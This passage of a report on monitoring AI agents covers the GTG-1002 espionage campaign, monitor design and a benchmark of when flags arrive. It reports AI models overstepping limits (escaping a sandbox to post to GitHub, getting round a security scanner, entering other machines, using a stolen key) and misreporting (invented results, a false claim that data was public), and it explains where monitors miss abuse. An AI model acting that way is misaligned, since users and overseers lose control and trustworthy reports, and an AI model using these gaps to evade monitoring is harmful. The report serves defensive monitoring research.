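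Agents also act too fast for people to read everything they do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which Claude handled thousands of requests at the peak, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Even two operations per second comes to 7,200 an hour, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 20 hours to review them. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data. Software that selects or summarises operations makes the work manageable, but the reviewer then depends on it to include the important ones.

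### What a ban cannot fix

Banning an account stops an abusive user, at least until that person opens another one. It doesn't prevent overreach by an agent, because the same model may overstep again for the next user who sets a similar task. If an agent was hijacked, banning its owner would punish a victim and leave the planted text in place.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had no user to ban. It paused some of its training for two weeks, tightened isolation and network controls, expanded its monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It then built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these simulations on its own models with the usual safeguards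 inactive, so the results are weak evidence of how either model behaves in ordinary use. But the test does measure the model's behaviour, which is what has to change in a case of overreach.

### What carries over from chatbots

When a person is responsible for an agent's abuse, much of the approach used to detect chatbot abuse still works. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 80% of which had misused Claude Code. The study gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on activity in the chat interface, Claude Code and the API. The choice of interface made no significant difference to the score, which suggests that a provider can assess an account in much the same way whether its owner chats with the model or runs it as an agent.

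Intent that a user states in a prompt also remains useful. The score adds the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, rather than multiplying them. Someone who says he wants to attack a company and builds working malware therefore still gets a substantial score when no victim is known.

Some familiar signs of a dangerous attacker have become less informative. The number of hacking techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27). Lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network, was a much better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which weights such activities heavily. The study covers only banned accounts, so it doesn't measure how often legitimate security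 testers would show the same signs.

### GTG-1002, a campaign run by people and an agent

The espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 shows both kinds of detection problem. People chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a framework that gave Claude Code small technical tasks, and they told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. This was a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

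Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and using that code to get in, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to steal.

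Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, so it is less precise than it looks. It also covers only tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system. Counting that effort would lower Claude's share. Klein also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

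Anthropic detected the campaign through its sustained activity, since the individual tasks looked legitimate. Its systems flagged unusual patterns that pointed to automated chains of tasks, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The report gives no starting date, so outsiders cannot work out how long the attackers went unnoticed.

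Counting techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. The group used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but Guru and colleagues later gave it the maximum risk score of 100. It differed from those accounts in how it had the agent link the stages of an attack together. Anthropic is now developing signals for that kind of behaviour, such as long sequences that the model executes on its own and decisions by the model to change direction mid-attack.

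Critics mostly attacked the published evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attacker's tools and computers that other defenders can search for. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without these indicators, other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners, but this did not let anyone else test the company's account.

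Others questioned how autonomous the AI had been. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, noted that outsiders did not know how often people had intervened or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that it looked like "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but thought the critics were missing that the AI largely ran the sequence itself, which was new.

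Claude's own statements were also unreliable evidence, because it often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator who believed these messages would have overestimated the damage.

The complaint about missing evidence still applies to GTG-1002, and the share of the work that was automated remains uncertain. The suspicion that agents could not do this sort of work now looks less plausible. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Its account of a Russian espionage group names the malware and includes a section for indicators of compromise, which partly answers Beaumont's objection. This is still one company describing what it saw on its own platform. The Hugging Face breach is separate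 evidence, from a different developer, that agents can break into a real organisation.

| | Chatbot abuse | Agent abuse | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Prompts and replies | Tool calls and their results | Requests to scan, break in and extract data |
| Unit to judge | A message or conversation | A whole run, or several linked runs | Many small tasks across sessions |
| User's role | Usually the culprit | Culprit, victim or unaware | Culprit, with a false cover story |
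| Who is harmed | The user, or others through a person's later acts | Often an outsider, directly | About 30 targeted organisations |
| Time to intervene | Often before anyone acts on the text | Sometimes only during the run | Hours for each stage |
| Human review | Practical for selected conversations | Needs software to select or summarise | Ten days, with Claude's help |
| Effect of a ban | Removes the user, who may return | Does not correct overreach or hijacking | Cut off the accounts Anthropic found |

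## How does a monitor turn an action log into a flag?

A monitor has to reduce a log, which may contain hundreds of entries, to one decision about whether to flag the run. Its builder chooses which events to collect, which part of the log the monitor reads, how often it gives a score, how it calculates the score, and how high a score must be to raise a flag. These choices largely determine how much the monitor costs and which kinds of abuse it misses.

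### From events to a first flag

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's operations, its reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanges with outside resources. The system stores the log in a separate environment that accepts new entries but prevents the agent from reading or changing old ones.

The builder then has to normalise the events, or put them into a common format. Errors at this stage are easy to overlook. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used recorded browser clicks by element number but not the button's text, so their rules could not be used to identify what the agent had clicked. Pramod and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, a model that checks chats for unsafe content, silently drops tool messages because its input format has turns only for a user and an assistant. They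 had to rewrite tool results as user turns so that the model could process them.

The **view** is the part of the log that the monitor reads before it gives a score. It may be the latest action, everything up to that action, or only certain kinds of entry. The **cadence** is the set of steps at which the monitor gives a score, such as every message, every action by the agent or every tenth action. The **score** is a number for how suspicious the run looks at that step, and the **threshold** is the lowest score that raises a flag. The first flag is the earliest scored step at which the score reaches the threshold:

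t* = min { t in C : s(t) ≥ θ }

Here C is the cadence, s(t) is the score at step t and θ is the threshold. If the threshold is 7 and a monitor scores four steps at 2, 4, 8 and 9, the first flag is at step 3. If no score reaches the threshold, the monitor doesn't flag the run.

A language model can give different scores to the same text, so Pramod and colleagues ask most of their monitors for five scores and take the mean. Averaging also produces finer steps between scores, so the threshold can be set more precisely. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them only a single whole number each time. When it read the whole history, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of legitimate runs, above their 10% limit. The only stricter threshold, 10, flagged no legitimate runs but caught only 55% of the abusive ones.

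The threshold should come from legitimate runs, because an operator has plenty of those and few confirmed cases of abuse. In one test, Pramod and colleagues set aside a tenth of their legitimate runs, took the highest score in each, and chose a threshold that about 10% of those scores would exceed. On the remaining runs, the false-positive rate was 13% for one monitor and 1.3% for another, so an operator would have to keep checking the rate after deployment.

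Software faults can also make it look as if no abuse is occurring. With its default settings, the model Qwen3.6 used up its output allowance on reasoning before it wrote a score, and the software recorded the lowest possible score instead. The monitor's AUC was 0.500, no better than chance, but rose to 0.967 when Pramod and colleagues switched the reasoning off. The fault also reduced the number of different scores from 303 to 10, and an operator can check that number without knowing which runs were abusive.

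### One log, four monitors

In this invented run, a journalist asks an agent for a table of road accidents by district from 2020 to 2025. The journalist tells the agent to use the transport ministry's website and leave blank anything that isn't public. Four monitors score each action from 1 to 10 just before the harness executes it, and the threshold for a flag is 7.

- **Rule** gives 10 if a website has refused access and the agent then sends that site another request. Otherwise it gives 1.
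- **One action** is a language model that reads only the action about to run.
- **Whole history** is a language model that reads the request and everything since, then rates the action about to run.
- **Two-stage** uses the same rule to choose actions, and has the whole-history model score only those.

| Step | Agent's action | Result | Rule | One action | Whole history | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
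| 1 | Searches for the ministry's accident data | Link to a data portal | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | Opens the portal | List of six yearly tables | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | Downloads the tables for 2020 to 2024 | Five files | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | Requests the table for 2025 | Refused: registered users only | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 5 | Opens the portal's public downloads page | 2025 is not there | **10** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
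| 6 | Searches the web for another copy | Press release with a national total | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 7 | Searches public code for the portal's address | A script that uses the portal | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 8 | Opens the script | Code with someone's access key in it | 1 | 2 | 4 | – |
| 9 | Requests the 2025 table with that key | One file | 10 | 3 | **9** | **9** |
| 10 | Merges the six tables | One table | 1 | 1 | 4 | – |
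| 11 | Checks the district totals | Totals match | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 12 | Reports that all the figures were public | End of run | 1 | 1 | 8 | – |

Bold type marks each monitor's first flag. The abuse begins at step 9, because neither the journalist nor the ministry had allowed the agent to use someone else's key. The rule flags step 5, where the agent only opened a public page on the ministry's site. If flags are scored per run, this one counts as correct because the run contains abuse, but a reviewer called in at step 5 would find nothing wrong and would probably let the agent continue.

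The one-action monitor never flags the run, because agents often send access keys with their requests and nothing in the action at step 9 shows whose key it is. The whole-history monitor also reads the refusal, the script and the journalist's instruction, and it flags the request before the agent sends it. Lowering its threshold to 4 would move the flag to step 8, when the agent was only about to open a public file.

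The two-stage monitor flags the same step as the whole-history monitor with two model calls instead of twelve. However, it depends on the portal refusing in a form that the rule recognises. If the portal had answered step 4 with an ordinary login page and a success code, the rule would not have selected step 9 for the model to score.

### Rules and baselines

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A single-event rule checks only the pending action, for example for a type of command or a pattern in its text. A sequence rule, like the one in the worked log, also requires a match earlier in the log, such as the agent receiving sensitive data before it tries to send something out. Rules take almost no compute to run and always give the same result for the same log, and a reviewer can see exactly what triggered them.

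Rules cover only what someone thought to include. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, rules determined which actions a language model would inspect, and in five abusive runs they skipped the action that mattered. The skipped actions were a software upgrade, a call in Python code that was missing from the keyword list, a final report and two browser clicks.

A baseline monitor compares a run with the normal behaviour of agents doing similar work. TraceAegis, which Zhang and colleagues cite but did not test, looks for deviations from expected structure and behaviour in this way. Suppose an operator's research agents send an average of 40 requests to a site, with a standard deviation of 10. A run that sends 240 is 20 standard deviations above the average, so the monitor can flag it without a rule about bulk querying. But this kind of baseline would miss the key at step 9, which adds only one request.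 It would also flag the first agent assigned to a legitimate but unusually large job.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge actions that nobody wrote a rule for. The simplest monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested reads only the agent's current message. It had an AUC of 0.90 on decomposition attacks and 0.92 on hijacking when run on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. This is better than one might expect from the worked log, probably because many harmful actions look harmful on their own.

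A monitor can also judge a single action in the context of earlier steps. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (2026) receives a proposed tool call, the user's request and the earlier steps. In a single pass, it predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. The first two predictions give a reviewer an initial indication of whether the cause is misuse or hijacking.

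*Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, June 2025) proposes sequential monitors for decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into requests that look innocent separately. After each new request, the monitor reads all the requests so far and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. Chen and colleagues found that even cheap models did this well.

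Pramod and colleagues reran the simplest of these prompts on Gemma 4, adding tool results to the list. The AUC was 0.945 on decomposition attacks but 0.511, close to chance, on hijacking. In their hijacking test, every run contains a planted instruction, and in the legitimate runs the agent ignores it. The monitor read the planted text but none of the agent's replies, so it had little basis for telling which agents had obeyed. The researchers then showed the monitor the agent's messages as well and asked it about the agent's latest action. The AUC on hijacking rose to 0.852 on Gemma 4 and from 0.617 to 0.987 on Qwen3.6.

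Another of their monitors received the agent's replies but was asked about the overall intent behind the tasks. It gave the top score to 63% of the legitimate runs in the hijacking test, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 63%. Asking the same model about the agent's current action, with the same history, raised the AUC from 0.521 to 0.985. The overall-intent monitor also rated refusals as suspicious. When an agent declined to continue with a harmful task, most of the models used for this monitor gave the refusal an average score of 8 or more out of 10. A refusal that mentions fraud appears to confirm that the task was fraudulent, even though the agent has stopped helping.

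Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools in the runs behind these figures. Planted instructions are also much rarer in ordinary traffic, so monitors that rate content would raise fewer false alarms there than in this test. Asking about the agent's action still worked better on every model that ran both versions.

A monitor can sometimes judge a run from excerpts instead of the full log. Pramod and colleagues adapted a method in which one model call picks out at least five quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent is, and a second call judges the run from only the task description and those quotations. On Gemma 4, the method's AUC was 0.953 on decomposition attacks and 0.990 on hijacking, about the same as for the monitor that read everything and judged the latest action. If the first call leaves out a step, the second cannot take it into account.

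### Models trained to recognise unsafe runs

The monitors above are general-purpose language models with suitable instructions. Guard models are trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. Most were trained on chats and typically judge whether the last message is acceptable. *AgentDoG* also includes guard models that judge whole trajectories. They label a trajectory unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the final answer is harmless.

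The Shanghai laboratory generated the training examples from its taxonomy. For each example, software selected a risk source, a failure mode, a type of harm and whether the agent would fall for the risk. Language models then wrote a matching task, tool calls and tool results. The dataset contains more than 100,000 trajectories, and about 52% of the generated examples passed quality checks. The laboratory then trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to output the right label. A separate prompt is used to get the three causal labels, which can help a reviewer decide where to look first.

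In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested AgentDoG's smallest version on six benchmarks using macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for unsafe runs and the F1 for safe ones. AgentDoG averaged 62.3 out of 100, ahead of the chat guards Llama Guard 3 (52.2) and Qwen3Guard (38.4). Training on trajectories helps, but AgentDoG's scores ranged from 43.3 to 92.7 across the benchmarks, so an operator cannot assume that a good published score will carry over to its own agents.

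Jiao and Anderson also investigated why guards miss unsafe tool use. They compared pairs of runs that had identical messages and final actions and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. A guard should score the unsafe run higher, but all three guards did no better than chance. When the runs differed in openly harmful content instead, the guards scored the unsafe run higher more than 70% of the time.

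The information was still present in the guards' activations, their internal numbers. A simple calculation on those from a middle layer ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly. Jiao and Anderson therefore built TACIT, which runs a log through an ordinary language model and classifies the activations without having the model write anything. In its simplest form the score is

s = σ(u · x + c)

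where x is the list of activations, u is a list of weights learned from labelled runs, c is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The operator then applies a threshold to s as with any other score.

TACIT reads the activations of a separate model that processes the log, so it also works on agents whose internals are inaccessible. OpenAI's activation classifiers on Astra instead read the activations of the model doing the work. Both approaches can be fast because the monitor does not have to write an answer. TACIT's response time was 82% lower than Qwen3Guard's.

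On the same six benchmarks, the simple version of TACIT averaged 80.7 and the best version 86.2, but TACIT had trained on other runs from those benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training, the simple version scored 62.6 and the best version 65.7, compared with 61.1 for AgentDoG. Most of TACIT's lead therefore came from training on runs from the same benchmarks. TACIT also returns only a number for a completed run, so a reviewer still has to find the suspicious step.

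### Summaries across many runs

Some abuse is visible only across many runs. A user who has an agent click a button on a website may be testing the site, but thousands of such clicks may be a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake traffic. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns among people who let Claude operate a computer.

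A language model first condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any effect on the outside world. Hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, then fit into a single prompt. The model reports the overall pattern of use, a level of harm that serves as the score, and the interactions that support its conclusion. Human reviewers read the worrying reports and check the cited interactions and a random sample of others before they act against a user.

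The model's instructions cover a list of known harms and anything else that is clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. When Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they found 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm.

Summaries of a user's overall activity are harder to check, and Anthropic published no error rates for them. By early 2025, the worst behaviour the system had found, apart from that of known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. That may mean there was little serious abuse, or that the system missed some. The system reviews interactions only after they end, so it can identify an abusive account but cannot stop an action in progress.

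### Rules first, then a model

Zhang and colleagues use rules that take little compute to select which pending actions a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviews. The model reads the task, the most recent log entries and a description of the rule that selected the action, then classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones in total flag the run. The system then blocks the pending action and shuts down the agent.

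Claude Sonnet 5.5 also revised the rules and the instructions over five rounds of tuning. The researchers accepted a revision only if it increased

J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × C/C₀

where C is the average number of tokens per run and C₀ is that number before any revision. The last term is a small penalty for cost. On the 80 runs used for tuning, J rose from 0.325 to 0.829.

They then replayed 149 new runs from a benchmark of simulated office tasks, 81 of them unsafe:

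| | Model checks every action | Rules choose, then model checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| False-positive rate | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Model checks per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The rules cut token use by 69% and halved the false-positive rate, but recall fell by almost nine percentage points. In five of the ten unsafe runs that only the full check caught, the rules had skipped the important action. In the other five, the model received the action but rated it as less serious than it was. The false-positive rate in the table is also uncertain, because the rate was 24.2% on another set of 74 runs.

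The recall figures are probably optimistic. Zhang and colleagues left out runs on which the benchmark's two labels disagreed, and those runs are likely to be harder. Also, 14 of the two-stage system's 59 correct flags came only from refusals. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes rejected a log because of its harmful content, and the researchers counted each rejection as a flag. In one case the word "silently" in the agent's task triggered the rejection, and the request went through once they removed it. Without the refusals, recall could be as low as 55.6%. Flagging a rejected log is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the monitor identified what the agent had done.

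### What rereading costs

Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens to the log. A monitor that reads only the latest step reads 200 × 500 = 100,000 tokens over the whole run. One that rereads the full history reads 500 tokens at step 1, 1,000 at step 2 and 100,000 at step 200:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × (200 × 201)/2 = 10,050,000

This is about a hundred times as much, and the gap widens as runs get longer. With 400 steps, the latest-step monitor reads 200,000 tokens and the full-history monitor 40.1 million. A narrower view or a slower cadence reduces the total. For the run of 200 steps:

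| View and cadence | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| Latest step, at every step | 100,000 |
| Whole history, at every tenth step | 1,050,000 |
| Last 20 steps, at every step | 1,905,000 |
| Whole history, at every step | 10,050,000 |

A monitor that scores every tenth step may flag abuse nine steps late. One that reads only the last 20 steps loses the user's original instruction, unless the builder keeps it in the monitor's input, as Zhang and colleagues do. These totals may overstate the cost of rereading, since model providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the full check used 47,800 tokens per run, of which 21,100 were recently processed text.

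The monitor's output also costs money. Pramod and colleagues tested four prompts, each with and without an instruction to reason before scoring. On Gemma 4, reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6, it used 38 to 113 times as many and slightly lowered the AUC for every prompt. Paying for the reasoning therefore looks like poor value on this benchmark.

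Large-scale monitoring takes computing power from other work. In remarks that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, but he gave no figure.

### A whole-run monitor in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that the company built after problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one run, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub. Programming agents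 routinely post there, so a monitor that read only that action would have had little basis for flagging it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops, checking for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set. When the monitor flags a run, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Leaving that decision to the user works better for overreach, where the user doesn't want the forbidden action, than for deliberate misuse.

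OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but gives no recall or false-positive rate. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so the comparison is less exact.

OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. In one, the model logged in to several of its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both did little damage, in the second case partly by luck. Under the definition based on permission, the attempt on other employees' machines was abuse even though it failed.

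### The agent's reasoning as evidence

An agent sometimes states its purpose explicitly in its chain of thought. In another case OpenAI describes, the model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions when a security scanner blocked it, and it found a way around the scanner. OpenAI says each step could look acceptable on its own. But the model had written, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to get past the scanner.

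Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning. An agent can also be wrong about its own work, as Claude was when it claimed during the GTG-1002 campaign to have obtained working passwords. A monitor should not lower its score for a forbidden action just because the reasoning next to it looks innocent.

Reasoning can also contain harmful material that the agent never acts on. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of safety judgements on reasoning models, someone asked a model how to hide mace from airport security. The model's reasoning described ways to conceal the spray, but its reply refused to help. If users can read the reasoning, it may be a problem in itself for a chatbot provider. For an agent monitor, though, a harmful idea that the agent rejected is not an abusive act, and scoring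 it as one would mean flagging agents for refusing.

In the worked log, suppose the agent reasons at step 9 that the key is public and the journalist wants a complete table. That would help a reviewer classify the run as overreach, but the agent would still not have permission to use the key. If the agent decides in its reasoning before step 12 to leave out how it obtained the 2025 figures, the false statement in the report is probably deliberate. The request at step 9 is abuse whatever the agent's reasoning, and it is visible in the log without any reasoning text. A monitor that needed the reasoning could not work on agents whose providers encrypt it.

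## How much abuse do monitors catch, and do they catch it in time?

Recall counts a flag as a success even if it comes before any abuse, as the rule's flag did in the invented accident-data run. Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, built their October 2026 benchmark to measure when in a run the first flag comes. Their best monitors flag more than 90% of abusive runs and at most 10% of legitimate ones. When an agent has been hijacked, the first flag usually comes at the right moment. In decomposition attacks, it often comes too early by the benchmark's standard, though some of those early flags would be useful in practice.

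### The harm window

The harm window is the stretch of a run from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal. It depends on three points in the log:

- **E**, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful
- **O**, the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal
- **O_exec**, the first tool call at or after O, which carries the goal out

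A monitor gets credit for a run only if its first flag, t*, falls inside the window W = [E, O_exec]. All three points are actions by the agent, because a harmful request or planted instruction does no damage until the agent acts on it. The same measure therefore works for both kinds of attack.

Pramod and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated run of 72 messages. The user wants a company's financial data, splits the job into small requests, and mixes in unrelated ones.

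| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts looking up the company's staff portal | Early |
| 14 | Drafts a phishing email to get employees' passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to employees | In the window (E) |
| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Announces that it will send the financial summary to an outside address | In the window (O) |
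| 68 | Sends it | In the window (O_exec) |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Late |

Message 14 is outside the window because an unsent draft has harmed no one. Message 1 is an ordinary web search, and a monitor that stopped agents at ordinary web searches would make them useless.

This window is 44 messages wide, and a flag at message 67 gets the same credit as one at message 25. By message 67 the employees have lost their passwords and the agent has broken into the portal, so a flag there would protect only the financial data. A flag inside the window can therefore stop the final goal but may come too late for some victims. Most windows are narrower. The median is 10 messages for decomposition attacks and only 2 for hijacking, where the agent usually follows the planted instruction immediately after reading it.

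### How the benchmark was made

The benchmark contains 6,219 synthetic runs. For the decomposition attacks, the researchers started from 582 harmful and 583 legitimate task lists in a dataset that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built for their sequential monitors. Each harmful list splits one goal into three to thirteen requests. Gemma 4 played the agent and made up the result of every tool call, so no real system was involved. A further 582 runs place harmless requests among the harmful ones, as in the phishing example. Another 1,644 runs end with the agent refusing to continue.

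The 2,828 hijacking runs start from recordings in AgentDojo, an older test of how agents respond to planted instructions. The researchers cut most recordings where a tool returned the planted instructions and had Gemma 4 continue from there. The agent obeyed the instructions in 1,881 runs and ignored them in 947, which count as the legitimate runs.

They tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were general-purpose models with different instructions, and three used guard models.

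### What the monitors caught

The table gives results for four monitors that run on Gemma 4, with the false-positive rate held to 10% or less.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Hijacking: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
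| Whole conversation, latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The overall-intent monitor has the highest AUC on decomposition attacks but is close to chance on hijacking because it reacts to the planted text itself. The dashes mean it had no threshold within the limit. The action monitor, which judges the latest action instead, has an AUC only 0.008 lower on decomposition. It is the better choice of the two because an operator seldom knows in advance which kind of abuse is coming.

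For decomposition, the action monitor flags 94% of the abusive runs but places its first flag inside the window in only 43%. Almost all the first flags outside the window are early. Late flags account for at most 3% of runs for every monitor whose timing the researchers broke down in detail.

These figures flatter the monitors, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately and did so on the same legitimate runs they used for scoring. The 94% and the 43% come from different thresholds, so no single setting achieves both. An operator has to fix one threshold before the abuse arrives. When the researchers did that, using a tenth of the legitimate runs to set it, the first flags on decomposition attacks fell as follows:

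| Monitor (on Gemma 4) | Before the window | In the window | After it | Never | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| Overall intent | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| Latest action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Quotations | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The action monitor's share in the window drops from 43% to 21%, below that of the simple monitor that reads one message at a time. The drop is partly due to chance, because it depends on one small set of legitimate runs. Averaged over 500 random choices of that set, the share is 26% for the action monitor and 33% for the single-message monitor. On Qwen3.6, the action monitor stays slightly ahead on the original set, with 40% against 36%. For hijacking, the choice of set hardly matters, and the action monitor on Gemma 4 still puts 94% of its first flags in the window.

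Model size matters more for detecting hijacking than for detecting decomposition attacks. On the smallest model tested, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the action monitor had an AUC of 0.90 on decomposition but placed only 26% of its first flags in the window on hijacking. With 27 billion parameters, that share rose to 94%. An operator who tested a monitor on a small model only against decomposition attacks could easily overestimate it.

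### Are early flags mistakes?

The overall-intent monitor scores poorly partly because of how the benchmark counts flags. The monitor scores every message, including the user's, and often flags the request just before the agent agrees to it. The window can begin only with a message from the agent, so that flag falls outside it. When the researchers counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's best in-window share rose from 17% to 41%, nearly the same as the action monitor's. An operator would have no reason to prefer the later flag, since acting on the earlier one stops the agent before it has committed to anything.

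Other flags come even earlier. Pramod and colleagues took 21 of them, from three monitors, and examined what the agent was doing when each was raised. In two cases the agent was already doing something harmful, and the benchmark's label was a few steps late. In 18 it was preparing, for example by drafting a phishing message, forging a document, searching for a target's credentials or profiling a private person from public pages. In the remaining case the agent was reading its own operator's mailbox, and the flag had no basis.

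Some of this preparation is already abuse under the earlier definition, because providers would ordinarily forbid writing a phishing email even if no one sends it. A reviewer who opened the run at message 14 would find the draft and have good reason to stop the agent. If the agent had only read public pages about a person, a reviewer might well let it continue, because a journalist or a recruiter might read them too. The value of an early flag therefore depends on whether the log already contains something a reviewer could act on.

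The 43% therefore understates how many flags are useful. The action monitor's share rises to 58% if the window opens four messages sooner and to 83% if it opens 16 messages sooner. The sample of 21 is too small to estimate what proportion of early flags would convince a reviewer, and a language model did part of the judging.

### When the agent refuses

The researchers changed the endings of 548 of the harmful decomposition runs to test whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. In one version, the agent declines at the first step labelled harmful. The earlier steps are unchanged, so the agent has done some preparation but nothing that the benchmark counts as harm.

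Monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these runs on most of the models tested, at thresholds that flag no more than 10% of ordinary legitimate runs. The overall-intent monitor flagged 82 to 99% of them on every model where it had a usable threshold.

The two kinds of monitor fail for different reasons. As described in the previous section, the overall-intent monitor reacts to the refusal itself, which is plainly an error. With few exceptions, the monitors that judge actions gave the refusal the lowest score or close to it. They flagged the preparation, so these are the same early flags as before, but in a run that ends in a refusal.

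Pramod and colleagues count all of these flags as false positives, because the agent never carries out the harm. This is reasonable for a monitor whose job is to stop the agent, because the agent was about to stop by itself and the flag takes a reviewer's time without preventing anything.

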